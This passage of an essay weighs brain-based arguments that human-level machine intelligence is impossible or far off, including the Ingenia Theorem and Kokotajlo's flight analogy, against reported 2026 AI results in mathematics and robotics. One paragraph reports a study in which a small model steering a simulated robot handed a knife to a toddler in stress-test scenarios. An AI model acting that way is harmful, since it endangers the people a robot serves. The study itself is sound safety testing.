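They are right about the drift, which is why nobody can forecast the exact path of a storm months ahead. But the drift matters only if the aim is to reproduce what one particular system will do. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for a single storm. At most one can match what happens, but the others can still be realistic. Similarly, a machine can answer a question well without giving the answer that a particular person would have given at that moment.

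A simulated hurricane can't blow the roof off a house, but Rapaport points out that a simulation can be the real thing when the process being simulated is information processing. A simulated calculator produces real sums, and a proof or a computer program is just as useful whether a person or a machine wrote it. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines could be conscious, but a machine could do most intellectual work whether or not it was conscious.

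The hurricane model shows that a learned model can make useful predictions about a system that is turbulent, chaotic and full of interacting parts. Brains may be much harder to predict than storms, so this doesn't show that anyone can model a brain. But for their argument to hold, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something about brains in particular that prevents a learned model from predicting them well enough to be useful.

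Even then, the argument would depend on their second premise, that engineers have to emulate the brain. Their own definition of AGI requires only a machine that copes with the world about as well as people do. Rapaport compares their reasoning to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

### A proof about learning from data

Cognitive scientists and computer scientists led by Iris van Rooij argue from computational complexity instead. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle have it. But they argue that learning the right program from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data. In their view, any system that people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

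They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person did in that situation. She needs to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves at least slightly like a person:

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, so a random guess succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The margin ε(n) may be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if situations are 100 bits long (n = 100), one of two possible behaviours is human-like, and the margin is 1/n², the program has to be right only 50.01% of the time.

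van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier for Dr. Ingenia in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and her method needs only a small probability of finding one.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for this task.
2. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. Either a short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which.
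3. Give these pairs to Dr. Ingenia's method as if x were a situation and y a behaviour.
4. Test the resulting program on new pairs. Repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
5. If it does noticeably better than chance, the first case holds. Otherwise, the second almost certainly does.

Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so she can't have such a method. van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by building language, reasoning and perception separately, because combining the parts would be intractable too.

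### Guerzhoy's reply

The flaw is in the third step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source a computer can sample efficiently, including sources unrelated to people. The proof therefore requires a method that can learn from all such sources, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that can learn from human behaviour.

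Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and writers mostly follow grammar. Some sources are practically impossible to learn from, such as one that scrambles its inputs with a good cryptographic function. The theorem shows that no fast method can handle every source, but computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are very hard to learn. The theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Similarly, the selection problem is NP-hard in general but easy for the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

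Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. Its mathematics would be unchanged if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. The argument would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. It would even imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

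van Rooij and colleagues believe they have found a minimum for the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low target. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder, by requiring her to learn from arbitrary sources. A problem that is easier in some ways and harder in others doesn't set a minimum.

One could try to repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some patterns that can't be learned. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because working memory is very limited. They can do more with pen and paper, but examples that include the written steps may be much easier to learn from. If the examples leave out essential information, such as the secret key to a code, no learner could predict the results, but a machine doesn't need to predict them to be intelligent.

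A better proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learner favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for instance, often check for the same small features everywhere in a picture, which helps because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. No bias helps with every possible source, but a good one can make a particular source much easier to learn. Guerzhoy claims only that whether AGI is tractable remains an open question.

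Language models are evidence against the broad conclusion that learned systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. The text so far can serve as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. A random guess from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would be right once in 50,000 tries on average, and language models do far better. They also tend to predict better when they are given more of the preceding text, even though this makes the situation larger. The Ingenia Theorem was supposed to rule out even a tiny advantage over chance as situations grow, so these results count against the broad conclusion even though language models aren't human-like in every respect.

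### Would the proof rule out children?

Children learn human behaviour partly from examples, and their data are much worse than Dr. Ingenia's. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain is a learning method of the kind the theorem covers. So if learning human behaviour from examples were intractable for every method, children couldn't do it either.

van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children don't start from nothing, because evolution gave them brains that are already suited to human life. But that is an inductive bias, and the theorem lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, including one with the same bias. The genome is also small enough that the bias can't be a stored list of responses to every situation.

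The sceptic might then say that finding the bias is intractable, and that evolution succeeded only because it had so much time. But even evolution's resources were small compared with what an exponentially growing search would need. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. If the work doubled with every extra bit in the description of a situation, it would exceed that total at 137 bits, or about 17 characters of text. Evolution wasn't copying an existing pattern of behaviour, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but its success suggests that finding a good learner doesn't require a blind search through all possible programs.

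The result the theorem proves is compatible with children's learning. No child could learn to predict the output of a good cryptographic function from examples, and machines don't need to be able to do so.

### Brette on brains and programs

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to a different assumption, that the brain is a kind of computer. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a 2026 book, he argues that a computer is something a user can program, and that brains aren't programmable. Programming a system means giving it instructions with a goal in mind. Evolution has no goals, and it doesn't set the strengths of individual synapses. Experience does change synapses, but only through particular biological processes, so a cat can't reprogram itself to play chess.

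Brette thinks mathematical models have hidden this difference. McCulloch and Pitts showed that their network could carry out any logical function if someone chose the right connections. Brette replies that a pile of transistors could too if someone wired it correctly, but an unwired pile isn't a computer. In the model, the connection strengths are parameters, which stay fixed while the network runs and which the modeller can change at will. A brain has no modeller, and its connection strengths keep changing as part of its own activity.

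If Brette is right, the brain has no program to copy. This would defeat the optimistic argument, made by some people, that the brain is a computer running a program and so another computer could run the same program. Comparisons between parameters and synapses would also become even looser, because a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, while a person's synapses change throughout life.

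Even if nobody can program a brain, a computer might still be able to simulate one, just as computers simulate hurricanes, which nobody can program either. Brette's argument also leaves open whether a programmable machine can be intelligent, because it is about what brains are, not about what computers can do.

The contrast with artificial networks is also weaker during training. The training program changes the connections in response to data, much as biological processes change synapses in response to experience. Engineers could let a network's connections keep changing while it is in use, and Brette's argument doesn't rule that out.

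## Does a machine need the brain's complexity?

Most sceptical arguments based on the brain depend on the premise that a machine as intelligent as a person must be about as complex as a person's brain. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence for this premise. He thought evolution would have produced an intricate brain even if a much simpler design could do the same work.

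### The brain has property X

Kokotajlo objected to a pattern that he found in many arguments:

1. The brain has property X, which seems important to how it works.
2. Nobody knows how to give an AI system property X.
3. Evolution took a long time to produce brains with property X.

Therefore machine intelligence is not near.

(He wrote about transformative AI, the milestone in Cotra's forecast, but the reasoning is the same for machine intelligence.)

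A friend who read Kokotajlo's draft suggested several ways in which brains differ from artificial networks: brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, healthy regions can take over from damaged ones, and neurons contain chemical processes that artificial networks leave out. Kokotajlo answered with objections that someone in the late 1800s could have made to flying machines. Birds flap and grow new feathers, while the machines of the time had propellers and fixed wings. A diagram of a bird's bones and muscles leaves out the tiny eddies of air around its feathers, which might turn out to be essential. Engineers built aircraft even though all these differences remained.

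He then imagined that machine intelligence needs only a fairly simple network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. He gave five reasons why the human brain would look just as it does now:

- Evolved organisms are usually hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards soar without flapping and had little idea how they did it. A complete theory of flapping flight is still missing.
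- A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder. Clever circuits in a smaller brain are a cheaper way to get the same abilities.
- Animals can't simply take ten times as long to learn, because a longer childhood gives predators and accidents more time to kill them. Instincts that work from the start save time.
- Evolution tries out variations on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so specialised circuits can accumulate at little extra cost.
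- An animal needs suitable motives as well as abilities. A very capable brain with no instincts might do nothing to help its owner reproduce, so much of the brain's complexity may direct behaviour without making the animal more intelligent.

The philosopher Chirimuuta cites an estimate that the brain accounts for 20% of the body's energy use at rest. At the same rate, a brain ten times as large would need twice as much energy as the whole resting body uses now. An artificial network ten times as large would need more chips and electricity, but its size isn't limited by food supply or childbirth.

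The point about motives is more speculative, since nobody knows how much of the brain's complexity motives explain. Motives and abilities are also hard to separate. Curiosity, for example, is an instinct that affects how much an animal learns.

### How much evidence a complex brain provides

Kokotajlo's argument is about evidence, and a small calculation shows why it works. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a probability:

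updated probability = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here *p* is the probability someone gives to machine intelligence being hard to build before thinking about the brain. The probability that human brains would be complex is *a* if machine intelligence is hard to build, and *b* if it is easy.

Suppose that someone starts with even odds (p = 50%), thinks a complex brain 99% likely if machine intelligence is hard, and 95% likely if it is easy:

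0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.51

So learning that the brain is complex should move this person only from 50% to 51%. It doesn't help the sceptic that 99% is a high number, because what matters is how much it differs from the 95%. With other values of b, the result can be very different:

| Chance of a complex brain if machine intelligence is easy (b) | Updated probability that it is hard |
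|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrations, since nobody can measure b. But they show why a sceptic has to argue that a complex brain would be surprising if machine intelligence were easy to build.

A sceptic could point out that no animal with a simple brain is highly intelligent. If a simple design were enough, some species should have evolved it by now. This is a fair reason to lower b, but probably not by much.

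Much of the intricacy that sceptics cite exists in animals at every level of intelligence. Receptors, hormones and electrical side effects make even a worm's neurons intricate, so we learn very little about what intelligence requires from finding them in human neurons.

The simple design in Kokotajlo's example also has to be very large, and animals can hardly sustain very large brains. If such a design needed ten times as many neurons as a human brain has, no animal would have it, even if engineers could build it easily.

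Other animals give the sceptic some support. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people but aren't more intelligent, so extra size is evidently not enough. *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that crows use tools and solve complex problems with about 2 billion neurons, so good organisation must count for a lot and can make up for a lack of size. Engineers, however, need to know how far size can make up for a lack of organisation. If these animals reduce b from 95% to 80%, the sceptic's probability rises to 55%.

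Listing many properties doesn't make the argument much stronger either. Ten independent properties, each with likelihoods of 99% and 95%, would raise a probability of 50% to 60%. One evolutionary process produced all the properties, so they would not be independent, and the increase should be smaller.

### "Too complex to have evolved"

Creationists have instead argued that the brain is too complex to have evolved. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB303* (2003), an entry in a catalogue of creationist claims, traces this argument to books from 1985 and 1995. It replies that complexity makes something hard to understand but not hard to evolve, and that evolution isn't limited to simple designs the way human designers are. It also points to the many brains and nervous systems of intermediate size. A sea slug has about 20,000 neurons, and jellyfish and their relatives have only a simple net of nerves.

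Brains evolved, so their extreme complexity doesn't by itself rule out that a process with no understanding of intelligence will produce intelligence. This matters for AI because neural network training, like evolution, improves a system step by step without understanding it. Creationists who say the brain is so complex that it needed a designer, and AI sceptics who say it is too complex for designers to match, both conclude that a process couldn't produce such complexity without examining what the process can do.

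The comparison with evolution counts only against claims that machine intelligence is impossible. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years, so a sceptic who accepts evolution can still expect engineers to take centuries.

### Engines and bird muscle

When Kokotajlo began the essay, he guessed that the main obstacle to powered flight had been engines' low power-to-weight ratio, and that aircraft arrived soon after engines caught up with bird muscle. Partway through the first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant then collected data on other engines, which showed that the ratio had risen over time and that powered flight began at about the point where it matched that of bird muscle.

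The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed around 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines. He suggested that AI might similarly arrive soon after artificial networks matched the brain in size and training.

Kokotajlo's assistant could not find the power or weight of many engines, and most of the figures for steam engines include the weight of the rest of the locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The value for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo didn't think better data would change the result much. He is probably right, since the bird muscle value would have to be off by a large factor to move the date by decades.

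Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, is a useful test of Kokotajlo's conclusion. Langley's engine had several times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. A powerful engine was not enough by itself. But the insight that Langley lacked did not take long to find, as Kokotajlo would have predicted.

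A power source much weaker than bird muscle can still keep an aircraft in the air, though. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, yet in 1977 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Condor, an extremely light aircraft covered in plastic film, around a figure-of-eight course. Much better design and materials let it fly on far less power than the engineers of 1903 needed. If AI is similar, the brain's size is a rough guide to what early designs need but is little help in forecasting what later ones will need.

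### What the analogy leaves out

Flight is a single example, and Kokotajlo chose it himself. He called it weak evidence and wanted someone to study many cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature.

Readers of the essay proposed nuclear fusion as a counterexample. An optimist in the 1950s might have expected fusion power soon after experiments reached the temperature of a star. Experiments passed the temperature of the Sun's core in the 1970s, but did not lead to a commercial power station. Kokotajlo replied that controlling the hot gas was another key variable, and that the Sun's enormous size provides that control. A reader added that the Sun is a poor model for a power station because its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, less than a human body, and a useful reactor has to produce far more.

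These answers are reasonable, but they are much easier to give after the forecast has failed. Nobody can be sure in advance that size and training are the right variables for intelligence, or that no third one is missing. Fusion therefore weakens the forecast that Kokotajlo drew from flight. It does not support the argument from complexity, because a star is far simpler than a bird, but people have found it much harder to imitate.

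Another reader objected that the comparison with flight makes intelligence look too easy. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. The contrast is smaller for lower levels of intelligence. NeuroLogica Blog's *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* describes how birds evolved complex brains separately from mammals. How often something evolves is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to build. No animal has wheels on an axle, but people were making carts more than 5,000 years ago. Still, the objection is a reason to treat flight as weak evidence.

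Kokotajlo's argument about brute force also contained a mistake. He claimed that a more powerful engine makes a working design easier to find, though he accepted that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. As an example, he described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. Readers pointed out that the low centre of gravity would not keep it steady, because the rotors' thrust tilts with the craft and so the weight underneath doesn't pull it upright. He admitted the error, which he found embarrassing because the example worked against his point.

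The mistake shows that extra power doesn't solve every problem. Small drones with four rotors fly well only because a computer corrects their balance many times a second. The general claim still holds, since a powerful engine can lift a crude and heavy design that a weak one can't. For AI, the claim means that larger networks can often do with less ingenious designs, and that researchers with more computing power can test more designs.

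### Two conditions for a good argument

Kokotajlo did not say that every argument from a missing property is bad. A good one has to show that:

- machine intelligence probably requires X, and
- engineers probably won't achieve X soon after artificial networks match the brain in size and training.

Planes didn't need most properties of birds to be useful. They use far more energy than birds and can't perch on a branch, but they can carry people across an ocean. Planes did need control in the air, but the Wrights solved that problem quickly.

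AI systems of late 2026 make it possible to check both conditions for several properties of the brain. Sceptics often mention two of these properties, varied neurons and brain-like wiring. Quanta Magazine reports that artificial networks have neither, and quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb saying that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians would have called extremely hard. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, it was a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, which states roughly that waves can't stay extremely concentrated for long. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional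 case in 2019. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a computer-checkable version the next day.

The October results also included the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about how little room a thin needle needs to point in all directions. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled the three-dimensional version only in 2025, after others had tried for five decades, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) recounts.

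Research mathematics at the highest level therefore does not need varied neurons or brain-like wiring. A sceptic who still thinks machine intelligence needs them has to name another kind of intellectual work that does. AI's clearest weakness in mathematics is explanation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports mathematicians' complaints that AI laboratories publish proofs people can barely follow. In one case, the computer-checked version of a proof did not match the accompanying paper. Nobody has shown that a lack of brain-like neurons causes either problem.

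### Learning from little data

Kokotajlo thought that learning from little data was one of the few properties that might support a good argument that transformative AI is far off. In the version he sketched, transformative AI would have to manage companies, lead armies or design chips. It would need to learn these jobs about as quickly as a person does, because a much slower learner would make many damaging mistakes, and the world might change before it had enough experience. This ability would also be slow to arrive, because researchers had tried for decades to match people, and larger networks were becoming more data-efficient too gradually to catch up.

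He did not accept this argument himself. He had not checked its claims and suspected that some were false. He also thought that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed to be as energy-efficient as birds.

Events since then have weakened the claim that progress would take decades. In late 2021, researchers presented EfficientZero, a system that learned a set of Atari video games from about two hours of play each and scored better than human testers on average. Atari games are simple, but the human testers had roughly the same amount of practice.

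Language models have also shown that a system can need enormous amounts of data in training but very little for a new task. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. A model gets five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Five episodes would be far too few to train a network from scratch, but the model could use them because it already had a great deal of knowledge about rooms, objects and programming.

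This resembles Zador's account of animals, which learn quickly because evolution has already shaped much of the brain wiring they are born with. For many tasks, a machine therefore does not need to learn from little data *from scratch*, although that ability would make training cheaper.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a wrong proof does almost no harm and a computer can check the result. A company that an AI system manages badly for five years can't simply start again. For work like that, where feedback is slow and mistakes are serious, Kokotajlo's first condition may still hold. Most current models also stop learning after training, as Psychiatric Times points out, and the notes they write are a limited substitute for the skill a person builds over years in a job.

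### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large language model needs thousands, according to Psychiatric Times. But a machine doesn't need to match the brain's efficiency for most intellectual work. Suppose a machine draws 10,000 watts, 500 times as much as a brain. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $1.50 an hour, far less than a mathematician's pay.

Chips cost more than electricity, so total prices are a better test than electricity costs alone. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten groups of open problems. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its usual prices, or $200 each. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, and OpenAI tried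 other major problems without success.

Harder problems can cost much more to solve. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents and spent "millions of dollars" on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company started on 1 September 2026 and published a solution a week later. No brain solves problems this way, and a company that can afford to do so doesn't need its machines to be as efficient as a brain.

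Energy could still limit how fast AI grows. Chirimuuta considers it reasonable to fear that the electricity demand of ever larger language models will hold back progress without a breakthrough in energy supply. This is a better argument than pointing to the brain's 20 watts, because it explains how inefficiency could stop companies from building the systems they want. But it depends on the price and supply of electricity, not on the complexity of the brain.

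Efficiency matters more for a robot that has to carry its own computer. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot can use it over the internet, but would probably need a smaller model of its own in case the connection fails.

### Hands and bodies

Machine intelligence doesn't strictly require a skilled body, so bodily skill fails Kokotajlo's first condition unless sceptics redefine machine intelligence to include physical work. Bodily skill is still worth examining because machines remain furthest behind people there, and it gives sceptics their best case that machines lack something the brain has.

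Some properties have proved unnecessary here too. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who devised a set of challenges for robots says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, using a model that learned from recordings of people guiding the robot through a task hundreds of times.

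A robot does not need a model built specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots, and by November 2026 general language models held the top two places. On five sets of tasks, the share that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time had risen from 25% to 43% in three months, after rising from 17% to 25% over the whole previous year.

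The humanoid test shows how uneven these skills are. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, and that Astra did equally well with a toy piano and an abacus. None of the nine got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the main problem, and whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. A separate program kept the robot balanced, so the test did not measure whether language models can do that.

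Astra is also slower than a person. A person can catch a slipping glass without thinking, while Astra, according to Understanding Robots, pauses for seconds before each movement and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Part of the delay comes from the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a team called Robocurve had Astra use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. When the team let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes. Ten attempts are few, but a fourfold gain in speed without any change to the model suggests that a lack of intelligence was not the main cause of the delay.

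Models that reason well in text can also misunderstand what is in front of them. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same everyday situations as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not the rate to expect in a home.

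The robots' mechanical parts are less of an obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as human hands. Reliability is harder to achieve, since a factory robot may have to repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years. At a 99% success rate, a robot that performs a task 300 times a day will fail about three times a day.

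A sceptic can reasonably say that machines still lack abilities they need for physical work, such as a firm grasp, quick reactions and a reliable sense of their surroundings. Kokotajlo's second condition is harder to meet while the systems are improving this fast. But forecasters have also been too optimistic about robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who expected one in every household by 2020.
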